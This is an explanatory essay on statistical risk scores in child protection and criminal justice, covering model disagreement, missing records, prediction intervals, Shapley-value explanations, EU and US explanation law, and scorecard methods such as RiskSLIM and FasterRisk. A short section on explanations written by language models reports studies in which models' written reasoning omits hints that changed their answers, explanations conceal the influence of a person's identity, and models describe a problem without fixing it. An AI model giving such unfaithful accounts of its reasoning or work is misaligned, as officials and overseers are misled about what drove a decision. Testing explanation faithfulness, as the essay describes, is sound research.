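Some of that spread comes from using data from Rome or Malmö to predict for patients in Leuven, and a county that trains on its own records would avoid this. The large training sets were also synthetic. Even so, the result shows that a narrow confidence interval can leave out most of the uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can improve decisions overall even if another good model would lead to different decisions for some patients, so they don't conclude that agencies should abandon such models.

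Other studies suggest that models often disagree less than this. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the number of good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and that disagreement may be much milder than a worst-case analysis implies. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that disagreement affects some patients much more than others, and that models able to learn more complex patterns disagree less because they are more accurate.

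When good models disagree, choosing between them is partly a policy decision. In its audit, the ACLU retrained the AFST without data on juvenile probation, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.737. But the share of families with a juvenile probation record labelled high risk fell by over 10%. Those records appear in 27% of referrals involving Black households and 9% of other referrals, so the choice affects the two groups differently.

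The auditors have a good case that accuracy alone didn't require the county to use these data. However, the AUC can stay almost the same while predictions get worse for a minority. Before dropping the data, the county should check whether the new model underestimates risk for children in families with a probation record.

Agencies could also report the disagreement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that companies supplying high-risk systems under the European Union's AI law search for equally accurate models and inform users about conflicting predictions. Greene and colleagues propose listing the reasonable choices at each stage of development and calculating a person's score under every combination. Neither approach covers every possible model, so even if five models agree, a sixth might not. A spread from 10% to 40%, however,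 is enough to show that the score depends heavily on the developer's choices.

### A low score may reflect an empty record

These models can also all give a low score because they lack the same information. Version 2 of the AFST sets a feature to zero if the data needed to calculate it are missing. In many categories, the county added another feature that marks the data as missing. For example, one feature records whether the mother smoked before pregnancy and another records whether that information is absent.

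A missing-data marker helps only if the software can detect that something is missing. Suppose a father moved to Pittsburgh last month after a year in jail in Ohio. His feature for time in the Allegheny County Jail is zero, which is correct, so the software marks nothing as missing. He looks the same as a man who has lived in the county all his life and never been arrested. The ACLU notes a similar gap in behavioural health records, which come from public agencies and probably leave out families who pay for private care.

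The model may be calibrated for children with no records as a group and still be badly wrong about newcomers. Suppose 1,000 children have no history in any database. 900 belong to settled families and have a 2% risk of entering foster care, while 100 belong to newly arrived families and have a 12% risk. About 30 of the 1,000 will enter foster care, so a calibrated model that can't distinguish the two groups gives every child a 3% risk. That is right on average but only a quarter of the newcomers' true risk.

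A score of 2 can mean that the county knows a family well and has found little to worry about, or that it knows almost nothing about them. The consequences can be serious, because a low score can trigger the default to screen out. Showing staff how many databases contained any record of the family would help them tell the difference.

### Prediction intervals and abstention

A probability can have an interval around it. Dawid gives "between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26 percent" as typical output from a violence risk tool. This makes sense as a range for the rate among people with the same profile. An interval for the outcome itself is much less useful when the answer is yes or no. For a child with a 20% risk, "will not enter foster care" would be wrong one time in five, so a prediction with 95% confidence has to include both answers.

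Conformal prediction is a general method for producing such sets of possible answers. The analyst takes past cases that weren't used for training and measures how surprising each outcome was by subtracting the probability the model gave it from 1. For 90% coverage, the analyst then finds a cutoff with at least 90% of these values at or below it, with a small correction for sample size. For a new child, the set includes every outcome whose value is at or below the cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, the sets will contain the actual outcome at least 90% of the time on average.

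That guarantee can hold despite serious failures. Suppose 900 children in past cases had a 5% risk and 45 of them entered foster care, while another 100 had a 50% risk and 50 of them entered. The values are 0.05 for the 855 lower-risk children who stayed home, 0.50 for all 100 higher-risk children, and 0.95 for the 45 lower-risk children who entered foster care. With the cutoff at 0.50, a child at 5% gets only the answer "stays home", and a child at 50% gets both answers. These sets include the actual outcome for 955 of the 1,000 children but miss it for 45 of the 95 who entered foster care.

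The analyst could instead guarantee 90% coverage separately for children who enter foster care and children who don't. In this example, every child at 5% would get both answers, while every child at 50% would get only "enters foster care", which is wrong half the time. The original probabilities of 5% and 50% are more informative than either version. Conformal prediction also can't give the individual margin of error that Hart, Michie and Cooke wanted, because the data still contain only one outcome per person.

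Abstention means the software gives no score when the evidence is too weak. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, requiring each prediction to rest on information equivalent to at least 10 patients. This is a low minimum, because if 2 of 10 similar patients had the outcome, the 95% interval would run from 6% to 51%. An agency could also abstain when equally accurate models give a family scores on different sides of a threshold. A probability near 50% is not in itself a reason to abstain, since it may be a precise estimate from thousands of cases.

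Staff still have to decide about a referral that gets no score, so abstention helps only if they can gather more information or judge these cases better than the model would. The agency should also report how often the tool abstains and for which families, because leaving out difficult cases can make the remaining scores look more accurate. Requiring a minimum number of similar cases would not catch the family who has just arrived from Ohio, because empty records are common and the training data includes plenty of cases that look similar. The agency needs a separate check for that, such as asking how long the family has lived in the county.

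## The reasons behind a score and the limits of explaining them

A screener who sees a score of 18 knows roughly how a child's predicted probability ranks, but not which records led to that score, so a wrong record is hard to spot. Allegheny's screeners can open the underlying data, but it contains hundreds of items, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). If the software has matched a father to another man's jail record, a screener has little reason to check that item unless the screen shows that it raised the score.

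Screeners can also easily count the same fact twice. Suppose a screener reads that a child has several earlier referrals and raises their estimate of the risk from 9% to 17%, an increase of 0.7 in log-odds. The screener then sees a high score and raises the estimate by another 0.7, to about 29%. If the score is high because of those same referrals, the second increase is a mistake.

A screener also needs to know whether the score already includes the caller's allegation. In the Colorado trial that *Better Together?* describes, the model left out the current allegation, so a low score was no evidence against it. Version 2 of the AFST includes the allegation, but only as broad categories such as neglect or truancy, so a screener who treats the allegation and the score as separate evidence will count the category twice.

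Nobody can tell a parent why the family received a risk score of 18. The investigator who visits the home hasn't seen the score, and the supervisor who did see it couldn't list the reasons for it. The ACLU notes that many families may not even know that the county uses a predictive tool.

### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

Some of this opacity is deliberate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services publishes a list of the variables in version 2 but releases their weights only on request. In the Colorado trial, the list of candidate features was public, but the county and the designers had agreed not to disclose which ones the model used. The AFST's designers told screeners little about the model because they feared that staff would enter data strategically to get the score they wanted. This risk is real because screeners choose the allegation categories, but the county could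 reduce it by showing the reasons only after the screener has entered the data and by logging any later changes.

Training staff to use a score is a separate problem from explaining it. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) watched three teams of Colorado screeners use a similar score on past cases. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. An hour of teaching might have helped that team more than publishing every weight.

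The model is still complex even if the agency publishes everything and trains its staff well. Version 2 of the AFST is a weighted sum, one of the simplest kinds of statistical model, but the LASSO method kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables, and many of them overlap.

A single call reporting a child for medical neglect 60 days ago can change six features: the child's number of referrals in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, whether the child has any earlier referral, the number of allegations in the past year, and the number of earlier referrals for medical neglect. If a father spent three months in jail last year and the records list him as both a parent and the alleged perpetrator, his jail time can change seven features, partly because the model uses both the number and the percentage of months in jail.

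Overlap makes the separate weights misleading. Say that the first four referral features have weights of 0.30, 0.25, −0.10 and 0.20. A recent referral then adds 0.65 to the log-odds in total, but someone who looked only at the third weight would conclude that an earlier referral lowers the risk. An explanation should therefore add up the overlapping features and show one figure for "earlier referrals". (Point systems simple enough to add up by hand mostly avoid the problem by using far fewer inputs.)

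### Splitting a prediction into contributions

To explain one prediction from a logistic model, an analyst compares the child with a reference case. For each feature,

contribution = weight × (child's value − reference value)

The contributions are in log-odds and add up exactly to the difference between the two cases. Suppose a model adds 0.25 for each earlier referral and 0.8 if a parent was in jail in the past year. The reference child has two earlier referrals, no parent who was in jail in that year, and a predicted probability of 10%, or log-odds of −2.2. The child in the new referral has six earlier referrals and a father who was in jail in that year, but is otherwise the same.

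- Earlier referrals contribute 0.25 × (6 − 2) = 1.0.
- The jail record contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8.

The child's log-odds are −2.2 + 1.8 = −0.4, which is a probability of 40%.

How much a factor contributes to a child's risk score depends on whom the child is compared with. If a child has six earlier referrals, those referrals contribute nothing when the comparison is with another child who also has six. An agency that displays contributions therefore has to tell staff whether the comparison is with the average referred child, the average investigated child or a child with no records.

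Most people find percentage points easier to understand than log-odds, but a feature's contribution in percentage points depends on the order in which the features are changed from the reference value to the child's own. The table shows what the model predicts when only some of the features have the child's own value and the rest have the reference value.

| Child's own records used | Probability | Score in the invented county |
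|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 12 |
| Referrals only | 23% | 18 |
| Jail only | 20% | 17 |
| Both | 40% | 20 |

The split between the referrals and the jail record depends on which the analyst adds first, and neither order is more correct. If the referrals go first, they account for 13 percentage points and the jail record for the remaining 17. If the jail record goes first, it accounts for 10 and the referrals for 20.

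The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation among players in a game, settles this by averaging over all orders. The referrals get (13 + 20)/2 = 16.5 percentage points and the jail record gets (17 + 10)/2 = 13.5. Together they make up the whole difference of 30 points. For a model with n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

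The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the child's own values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

With 126 features, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ such sets for each feature, so software has to sample them or use a shortcut. For a weighted sum, there is an exact shortcut. If the features left out take values from other children's records, the Shapley values in log-odds equal the simple contributions above, with the average child as the reference. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies Shapley values to predictions in this way.

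Overlapping features also cause problems here. When the software replaces some of a child's values with those from another record, it can create a record of a child with two referrals in the past 90 days and none in the past year. The arithmetic still works for a weighted sum, but the explanation of a model made of decision trees may depend on predictions for children who could not exist.

### From contributions to score points

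Staff can't tell from a log-odds contribution how far a feature moved the score. An increase of 0.4 raises one child's probability from 2% to about 3%, which would probably raise the score in the invented county. The same increase raises another child's probability from 40% to about 50%, but that child's score stays at 20.

The same gap would have affected the ACLU's matched cases, in which one behavioural health record added between 0 and 3 points. A list of log-odds contributions would have shown the record's contribution as the same size whether it left a family's score unchanged or raised it from, say, 15 to 18. In the second case, the default would have been to investigate the family. The auditors also found that retraining the model without behavioural health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

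One remedy is to explain the score instead of the probability. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) does this for rankings. It keeps the Shapley formula but changes v to give an item's rank, or whether the item is in the top group, instead of its raw score. In one example, a ranking of 189 American computer science departments, Texas A&M's publications in interdisciplinary areas contributed most to its raw score, but its publications in systems research contributed most to its rank.

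Even a published formula can mislead people about what drives a ranking. In another example, a college scores eight applicants with weights of 0.4 for grades, 0.4 for a test and 0.2 for an essay. The top four are in the same order if the college uses the essay alone. Although the essay has the lowest weight, it separates the applicants best because their other marks vary less.

The same method is easier to apply to the AFST, because the software compares each child with fixed cut points rather than with the other children referred that day. For the child with six earlier referrals, an analyst can put the scores from the table into the formula. The referrals add 6 points if they come first and 3 if they come second, and the jail record adds 5 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. For the default rule, v is 1 if the score is at least 18 and 0 otherwise.

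| Feature | Log-odds | Percentage points | Score points | Default to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals | 1.0 | 16.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Jail record | 0.8 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The referrals alone account for the default, because the score reaches 18 with them and stays below 18 without them, regardless of the jail record. The first three columns make the two records look about equally important, so a supervisor deciding on an override needs the last column more than the first.

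*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on a record's values from explanations based on the ranking function, and applies Shapley values to the function's parameters. For example, a family could ask why its jail record mattered, or why the county gave jail records so much weight. An explanation of the family's score takes the weights as given, so it can't answer the second question, which is about policy.

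### A contribution is not a cause

A contribution describes how the model uses a record, which may not itself have affected the child's safety. One screener in the Sibyl study noticed that missing birth dates for two parents appeared as a large protective factor. Missing dates don't themselves protect a child, and they presumably went along with something else in the data, such as parents who were not living in the home.

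The same mistake is harder to notice when the feature is plausible. A record of a mother's treatment for depression might raise a score because it marks families with a problem that needed treating, even though the treatment itself may be making the child safer. A reader could wrongly conclude that the treatment is a bad sign. One Allegheny worker told researchers that a parent who keeps up with medical care shouldn't score worse for it.

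This limits what an explanation can offer a family. A parent can't change the AFST features that record whether someone has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. In the ACLU's data, the jail feature applied to 65% of referrals involving Black households and 40% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without these "ever" features, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. A family could do more to change its score under a model without them, though counting only recent jail records would still not show that jail caused any danger.

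Sound explanation methods can also disagree. Suppose another child would score 18 with either the referrals or the jail record alone. An analyst who removes one record at a time finds that neither matters, because the other is enough for an 18. The Shapley method gives each record half the credit. Both calculations are right, but one tests what a single correction would change and the other divides the result among its sources. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) likewise compares SHAP with a score derived from theories of causation and finds the two somewhat correlated but different in their mathematics. ("Causation" here still means changing the inputs to a model, not changing a family's life.)

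An agency should choose an explanation method that suits the task. If a parent says a record is wrong, the agency should recalculate the score with that record corrected. If a supervisor wants a summary of a family's history, Shapley values are probably better.

### What screeners find helpful

The Sibyl project is the most direct test of such explanations in child protection. In December 2019 the researchers spent two days watching screeners in a Colorado county, who discussed each case for five to ten minutes and listed "risk factors" and "protective factors". Then 19 screeners, in three teams, reviewed seven to nine past referrals, each with a score from 1 to 20. They tended to ignore the score when it conflicted with their intuition, and wanted to know the reasons behind the score.

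The researchers designed five displays. One listed each factor's contribution, calculated with SHAP, as a red or blue bar. A "sandbox" let users change up to four facts and see the new score. A third display showed which factors matter most in general, and a fourth showed how factors were distributed among children in past cases who had a given score. The fifth showed similar past cases, but the researchers left it out of the formal tests because screeners worried that it would encourage biased decisions.

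Twelve data and social scientists and 13 screeners then tested the remaining four displays. Each person received seven written allegations from real referrals, with names changed and artificial data for the other factors. After each case, they decided whether to investigate and marked which of the displays had helped.

| Display | Helpful to screeners (73 case reviews) | Helpful to non-experts (75 case reviews) |
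|---|---|---|
| Contributions for this case | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| General importance of factors | 0% | 0% |

Users clearly preferred contributions, but the size of the gap may partly reflect the design, because the contributions page was the default and users saw it without clicking anything. More importantly, Zytek and colleagues measured what people said helped them. They did not measure whether people made better decisions, and the cases had no real outcomes to check against.

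Screeners also seem to have trusted the model more because its scores matched their own views than because it gave them insight. A match was the most common answer when the researchers asked participants what had made them trust the model more or less. This is worrying because reasons are most valuable when the score and the screener disagree. The non-experts said they relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One non-expert used a score to justify closing a case without looking at the factors in detail.

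The sandbox deserves more attention than its low rating suggests. It handles the problem of scale best because it shows an effect in score points, which the bars don't. But it is also the easiest display to mistake for a causal claim, and screeners feared that people would read it as advice about what to change in a family. They thought it would work better for supervisors reviewing past decisions, which seems sensible.

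Many of the complaints were about the factors. The model had 461 of them, and the first design listed them all, including those with almost no weight. Several factors described the same fact, so a child's age in years could show no effect while an age group showed a large one. The revised screen showed ten factors by default, merged the overlapping ones and added up their contributions. It also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

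Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, asked 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors about ten ideas for changing the AFST. They presented most of the ideas as sketches, and not every participant saw all ten.

| Idea | Workers who found it at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|
| Remove or add facts and recalculate the score | 8 of 8 |
| Show factors the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 |
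| Show what the model did and didn't consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give feedback on the worker's past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The numbers are tiny, and liking a sketch doesn't show that workers would make good decisions with a working tool. Their comments are more informative. The workers wanted to see how much each factor counted and to open the record behind it. One screener, shown a factor for a mother's fourth referral, said it could be the "fourth referral on the same incident", from neighbours reporting each other in a feud. A bar labelled "four earlier referrals" would look the same if the referrals were about four separate injuries.

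The most popular idea was to let workers change the model's inputs. They could then remove relatives who had died or had no contact with the child. A supervisor also wanted to discount a father's jail term from ten years ago if he had since led a stable life. Removing a dead relative corrects the description of the household, but removing a true jail record replaces the model's estimate with the worker's judgement, and nobody has tested the new number as a probability. The worker may well have relevant information that the model lacks, but it would be more honest to leave the score alone and record the reason for disagreeing. Several workers suggested a similar safeguard, either showing the supervisor both scores or requiring a written justification for each change.

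Screeners may also do well without reasons for each score. The Colorado trial found benefits for children even though its teams got no such reasons, although they knew the model's inputs and what it predicted. No trial in this setting has yet compared scores with and without contributions.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model could turn a list of contributions into two readable sentences. If it only rewrites figures that other software has calculated, a program can check each number and direction against the list. The main danger is wording that sounds like a claim about what endangers the child. For example, the model might shorten "the father's jail record raised the prediction relative to the average child" to "the score is high because of the father's time in jail".

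The problem is more serious if a language model estimates the risk and then explains its own answer. The explanation is also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the number. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what influenced the output.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by including hints about the answer in questions. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The test is still a good one, but both models are nearly two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

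In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed individual facts in a question and compared how each change affected the model's answer with which facts its explanation cited. On medical questions, the explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they could hide the influence of a person's identity. This would be especially harmful in child protection, where an explanation might cite a messy home when the family's race had changed the estimate.

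Newer models can also describe a problem correctly without dealing with it, as often happened in Zhang and Coston's coding test. An official who read only the explanation would have thought the problem was solved.

An agency can run a version of Matton and colleagues' test itself. If the explanation cites a jail record, staff can delete the record, ask for the probability again and see whether it falls. They should also change facts that the explanation leaves out, such as a name or a neighbourhood, since a faithful explanation has to mention whatever affects the probability. The test requires many cases and repeated runs, because a language model's output can vary between runs.

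### What the law requires

European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

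The ruling matters beyond credit, because an agency can't avoid the rule just by having a person sign the decision. A European child protection agency with a default rule like Allegheny's might fall under it. But Allegheny's staff override nearly a fifth of the high-risk defaults, which would be an argument against applying the rule.

In February 2025, the Court explained in case C-203/22 what a person can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to hand it over to a court or regulator, which would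 weigh the two sides' interests.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. This favours explanations in terms of the score. For the child in the worked example, the explanation could be, "With two earlier referrals instead of six, the score would have been 17, and investigation would not have been the default." Log-odds contributions alone would probably not meet the standard.

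Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" for people seriously affected by a decision that relies on one of the Act's listed high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The list includes credit scoring but doesn't name child protection screening. The right is due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would delay the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, without changing the date for Article 86. The right may therefore have little practical force until those rules apply.

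In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Lenders usually give reasons using standard reason codes, such as "length of employment". The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

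The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. These are the contributions described earlier with two different reference cases, and they can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
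|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 15 | 17 |

Compared with all applicants, this invented applicant falls furthest short on payment history, by 15 points. Compared with those who just passed, the largest gap is 12 points, on length of credit history. The second comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

A lender that gives reason codes doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough. Regulation B also covers only credit, so it gives a parent in Pittsburgh the right to the reasons for a refused car loan but not for an AFST score.

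## Point systems simple enough to add up by hand

A point system gives each of a few features a small whole number of points. Staff add up the points and look up the total in a table of probabilities. The points and the table are the whole model, so an agency has less to explain than it would with a model too long to read. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces such systems back at least to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored people from 0 to 21 to predict whether they would succeed on parole.

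A modern example is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the chance that a patient in intensive care will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. Ustun and Rudin developed it with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital from 5,427 EEG recordings of patients' brain activity (*Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, 2019).

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
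| Any of three listed EEG patterns | 1 |
| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The second table comes from the logistic formula:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(intercept + total)))

The intercept here is −3, and each point adds 1 to the log-odds, a much coarser step than a point on a credit score. A patient with earlier seizures and epileptiform discharges has 2 points, so p = 1/(1 + e^1), or 27%. If the record of earlier seizures turns out to belong to someone else, the total drops to 1 and the probability to 12%, which a doctor can work out at the bedside.

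On recordings held out of training, 2HELPS2B, which uses six features, performed only slightly worse than a logistic regression with 29. Its AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.844 for the regression, and its calibration error was 2.7%, compared with 2.6%.

### Why rounding can damage a model

Developers have often made point systems by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Liu and colleagues give an example with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose the risk is 10% for a person with none of these features. Someone with only the last three features has a 21% risk under the original weights, but the rounded weights leave them at 10%. For someone with only the first feature, rounding lowers the risk from 32% to 23%.

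The model may also be poor before rounding, because LASSO penalizes the size of the weights. A penalty strong enough to remove most features also shrinks the weights of those that remain.

Multiplying the weights before rounding preserves more detail. Scaling the example's weights so that the largest is 5 and then rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. These are close to the right proportions, but the totals are about 3.4 times too large to use as log-odds. Unless the formula divides the total by 3.4, its probabilities will be too extreme.

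Ustun and Rudin compared these shortcuts with their own method, RiskSLIM. They allowed at most five features, each worth between −5 and 5 points. The table shows the AUC, then the calibration error, for three of their six datasets.

| Outcome | Plain rounding | Multiplying, then rounding | One point per feature | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.814, 25.4% | 0.854, 2.6% |
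| Rearrest after prison | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.698, 21.8% | 0.699, 2.4% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.842, 8.5% | 0.843, 5.0% |

For rearrest, a scorecard that added or subtracted one point for each feature ranked people as well as RiskSLIM did. RiskSLIM's own scorecard for those data also uses only single points. Its advantage there was almost entirely in calibration, and a developer could make up some of the difference by applying Platt scaling to the simpler scorecard. When Ustun and Rudin tried this, the probabilities improved, but on some scorecards a higher score still sometimes had a lower observed risk.

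### How RiskSLIM chooses the points

RiskSLIM searches for the best whole numbers directly. It minimizes

average loss + C × number of features used

The loss for each case is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For a patient with a predicted seizure risk of 27%, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if a seizure occurs and −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if not. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses. C is the largest increase in average loss that the developer would accept to drop one feature. The penalty depends only on how many features the model uses, so unlike LASSO's, it doesn't shrink their points.

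The developer also sets bounds on the points and can add other rules, such as that earlier seizures must never lower the risk. The search is still very large, because the rearrest data have 48 features and there are about 170 billion ways to assign points from −5 to 5 to at most five of them.

RiskSLIM uses cutting planes to avoid checking every combination of points. Plotted against the points, the average loss forms a bowl, so it never dips below a straight line that just touches it. Suppose a trial scorecard gives a feature 1 point and has a loss of 0.50, and the loss is falling there by 0.10 per extra point. Giving the feature 2 points can't reduce the loss below 0.40 if nothing else changes. If the software has already found an equally short scorecard with a loss of 0.38, it can rule out the 2-point version without going back to the data.

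With many features, the line becomes a plane. Each trial adds another plane, and together the planes fit the bowl more closely from below. When the lowest value the planes allow, including the penalty, equals the value of the best scorecard found so far, this proves that no better scorecard exists under the rules.

That proof helps show how much a restriction lowers a scorecard's performance. The Massachusetts doctors later asked for a version with at most four inputs and several other restrictions. RiskSLIM's best scorecard had an AUC of 0.801, while the best rounding method that met the same restrictions reached about 0.75. A team that had tried only rounding would have blamed the restrictions for a loss that came mostly from rounding.

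The proof can take a long time, though. With a limit of 20 minutes, RiskSLIM completed the proof for only two of the six datasets. For a dataset of spam emails, the best possible value could still have been 28% lower than the value RiskSLIM had found.

### Faster and newer methods

FasterRisk gives up the proof in exchange for speed. It first builds a short logistic regression, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It then swaps individual features to collect other models that are nearly as good. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by a range of factors and rounds them one by one, so that later choices can compensate for earlier errors. The formula divides by the chosen factor m:

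p = 1/(1 + exp(−(intercept + total)/m))

One point can then be worth less than 1 in log-odds, which allows finer distinctions. Liu and colleagues report that FasterRisk finished within minutes and had higher AUCs than RiskSLIM. On one set of credit data, RiskSLIM reached the 15-minute time limit whenever it was allowed to use more than one feature.

FasterRisk produces many scorecards from the same data, and the developer has to pick one. Two of its scorecards for breast tumours had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. The first subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the second ignores oval shapes and adds 1 point for patients aged 45 or over. For a 50-year-old with an oval tumour and none of the other listed features, the first gives a 23% risk of cancer and the second 35%. Simple models, like complex ones, can therefore give the same person different risks. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon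 sets* (2025) describes a way to search among scorecards that perform almost equally well for those that most favour one group over another.

Newer methods also define the best scorecard differently. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) maximizes a lower bound on the AUC and limits the number of questions rather than features, since one question about age can supply several features. AUC measures only ranking, so converting the totals to probabilities requires a further step, such as Platt scaling.

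Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, instead maximize

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) ÷ all cases

Here t is the probability at which someone acts. When t is 0.20, four false alarms cancel out one correct warning, the same trade-off as in the cost rule for setting bands. The method adds up the net benefit over several values of t and assigns each band of point totals the rate observed for that band in the training data.

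Those bands can hide as much as the labels on other tools. In Chi and Birbil's loan example, a borrower under 52 with a past delinquency, no use of their credit limit and no other points has a total of 9 and a risk of 2.8%. If the borrower uses 10% of the limit, the total rises to 10 and the risk to 14.0%. The jump is so large because the 2.8% is an average over everyone with 9 points or fewer.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

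Chi and Birbil also compared their method with RiskSLIM and two standard models. The table gives the AUC on test data, then the calibration error.

| Outcome | Chi and Birbil | RiskSLIM | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan delinquency | 0.841, 0.002 | 0.814, 0.012 | 0.842, 0.004 | 0.839, 0.011 |
| Income over $50,000 | 0.880, 0.013 | 0.881, 0.029 | 0.891, 0.016 | 0.894, 0.036 |
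| Spam | 0.951, 0.011 | 0.969, 0.039 | 0.959, 0.041 | 0.987, 0.027 |
| Heart disease | 0.819, 0.079 | 0.853, 0.132 | 0.870, 0.137 | 0.892, 0.130 |

For loans, a scorecard with four features matched a logistic regression with eight. For heart disease, the new method's AUC was 0.07 below XGBoost's, although that dataset has only 303 patients and the results varied widely between test samples.

The other three scorecards were fairly long, with an average of 22 features for income, 33 for spam and 16 for heart disease, so these results mostly show that using whole-number points reduces performance only slightly. Shortening the list can reduce it more. RiskSLIM's AUC for spam was 0.928 with five features in Ustun and Rudin's tests and 0.969 with about 35 in Chi and Birbil's.

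### The Public Safety Assessment

Courts in several American states use a point system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It has separate scores for missing court, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity. The published formula for new criminal activity uses seven features:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
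| Another charge already pending | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and a second table converts it to a scale from 1 to 6:

| Total | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |
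|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge, a misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date has 7 points and a scaled score of 5. If the missed date is a clerical error, the total is 6 and the scaled score 4. Another defendant has 11 points, 2 of them for a jail sentence that belongs to someone else. Correcting the record lowers the total to 9, but the scaled score stays at 6, so a judge who sees only that score can't see the correction. The scaled score has the same problem as ranked groups, since its top value covers the widest range of totals. Like the raw total, it also leaves out the probability.

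A court can avoid some of this by showing judges the raw total, as Kentucky does, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020). If a tool must have categories, its developers can at least choose the categories and the points together. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) does this for a hospital tool that rates patients' risk of falling.

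Wang and colleagues tested the PSA on about 250,000 Kentucky records. In predicting any new conviction from a charge within two years, the PSA had an AUC 0.003 higher than RiskSLIM's. The best interpretable models came within 0.01 of XGBoost's AUC on every two-year outcome, but some of these were additive models with too many parts to sum by hand. At higher PSA totals, reoffending rates differed between groups with the same score.

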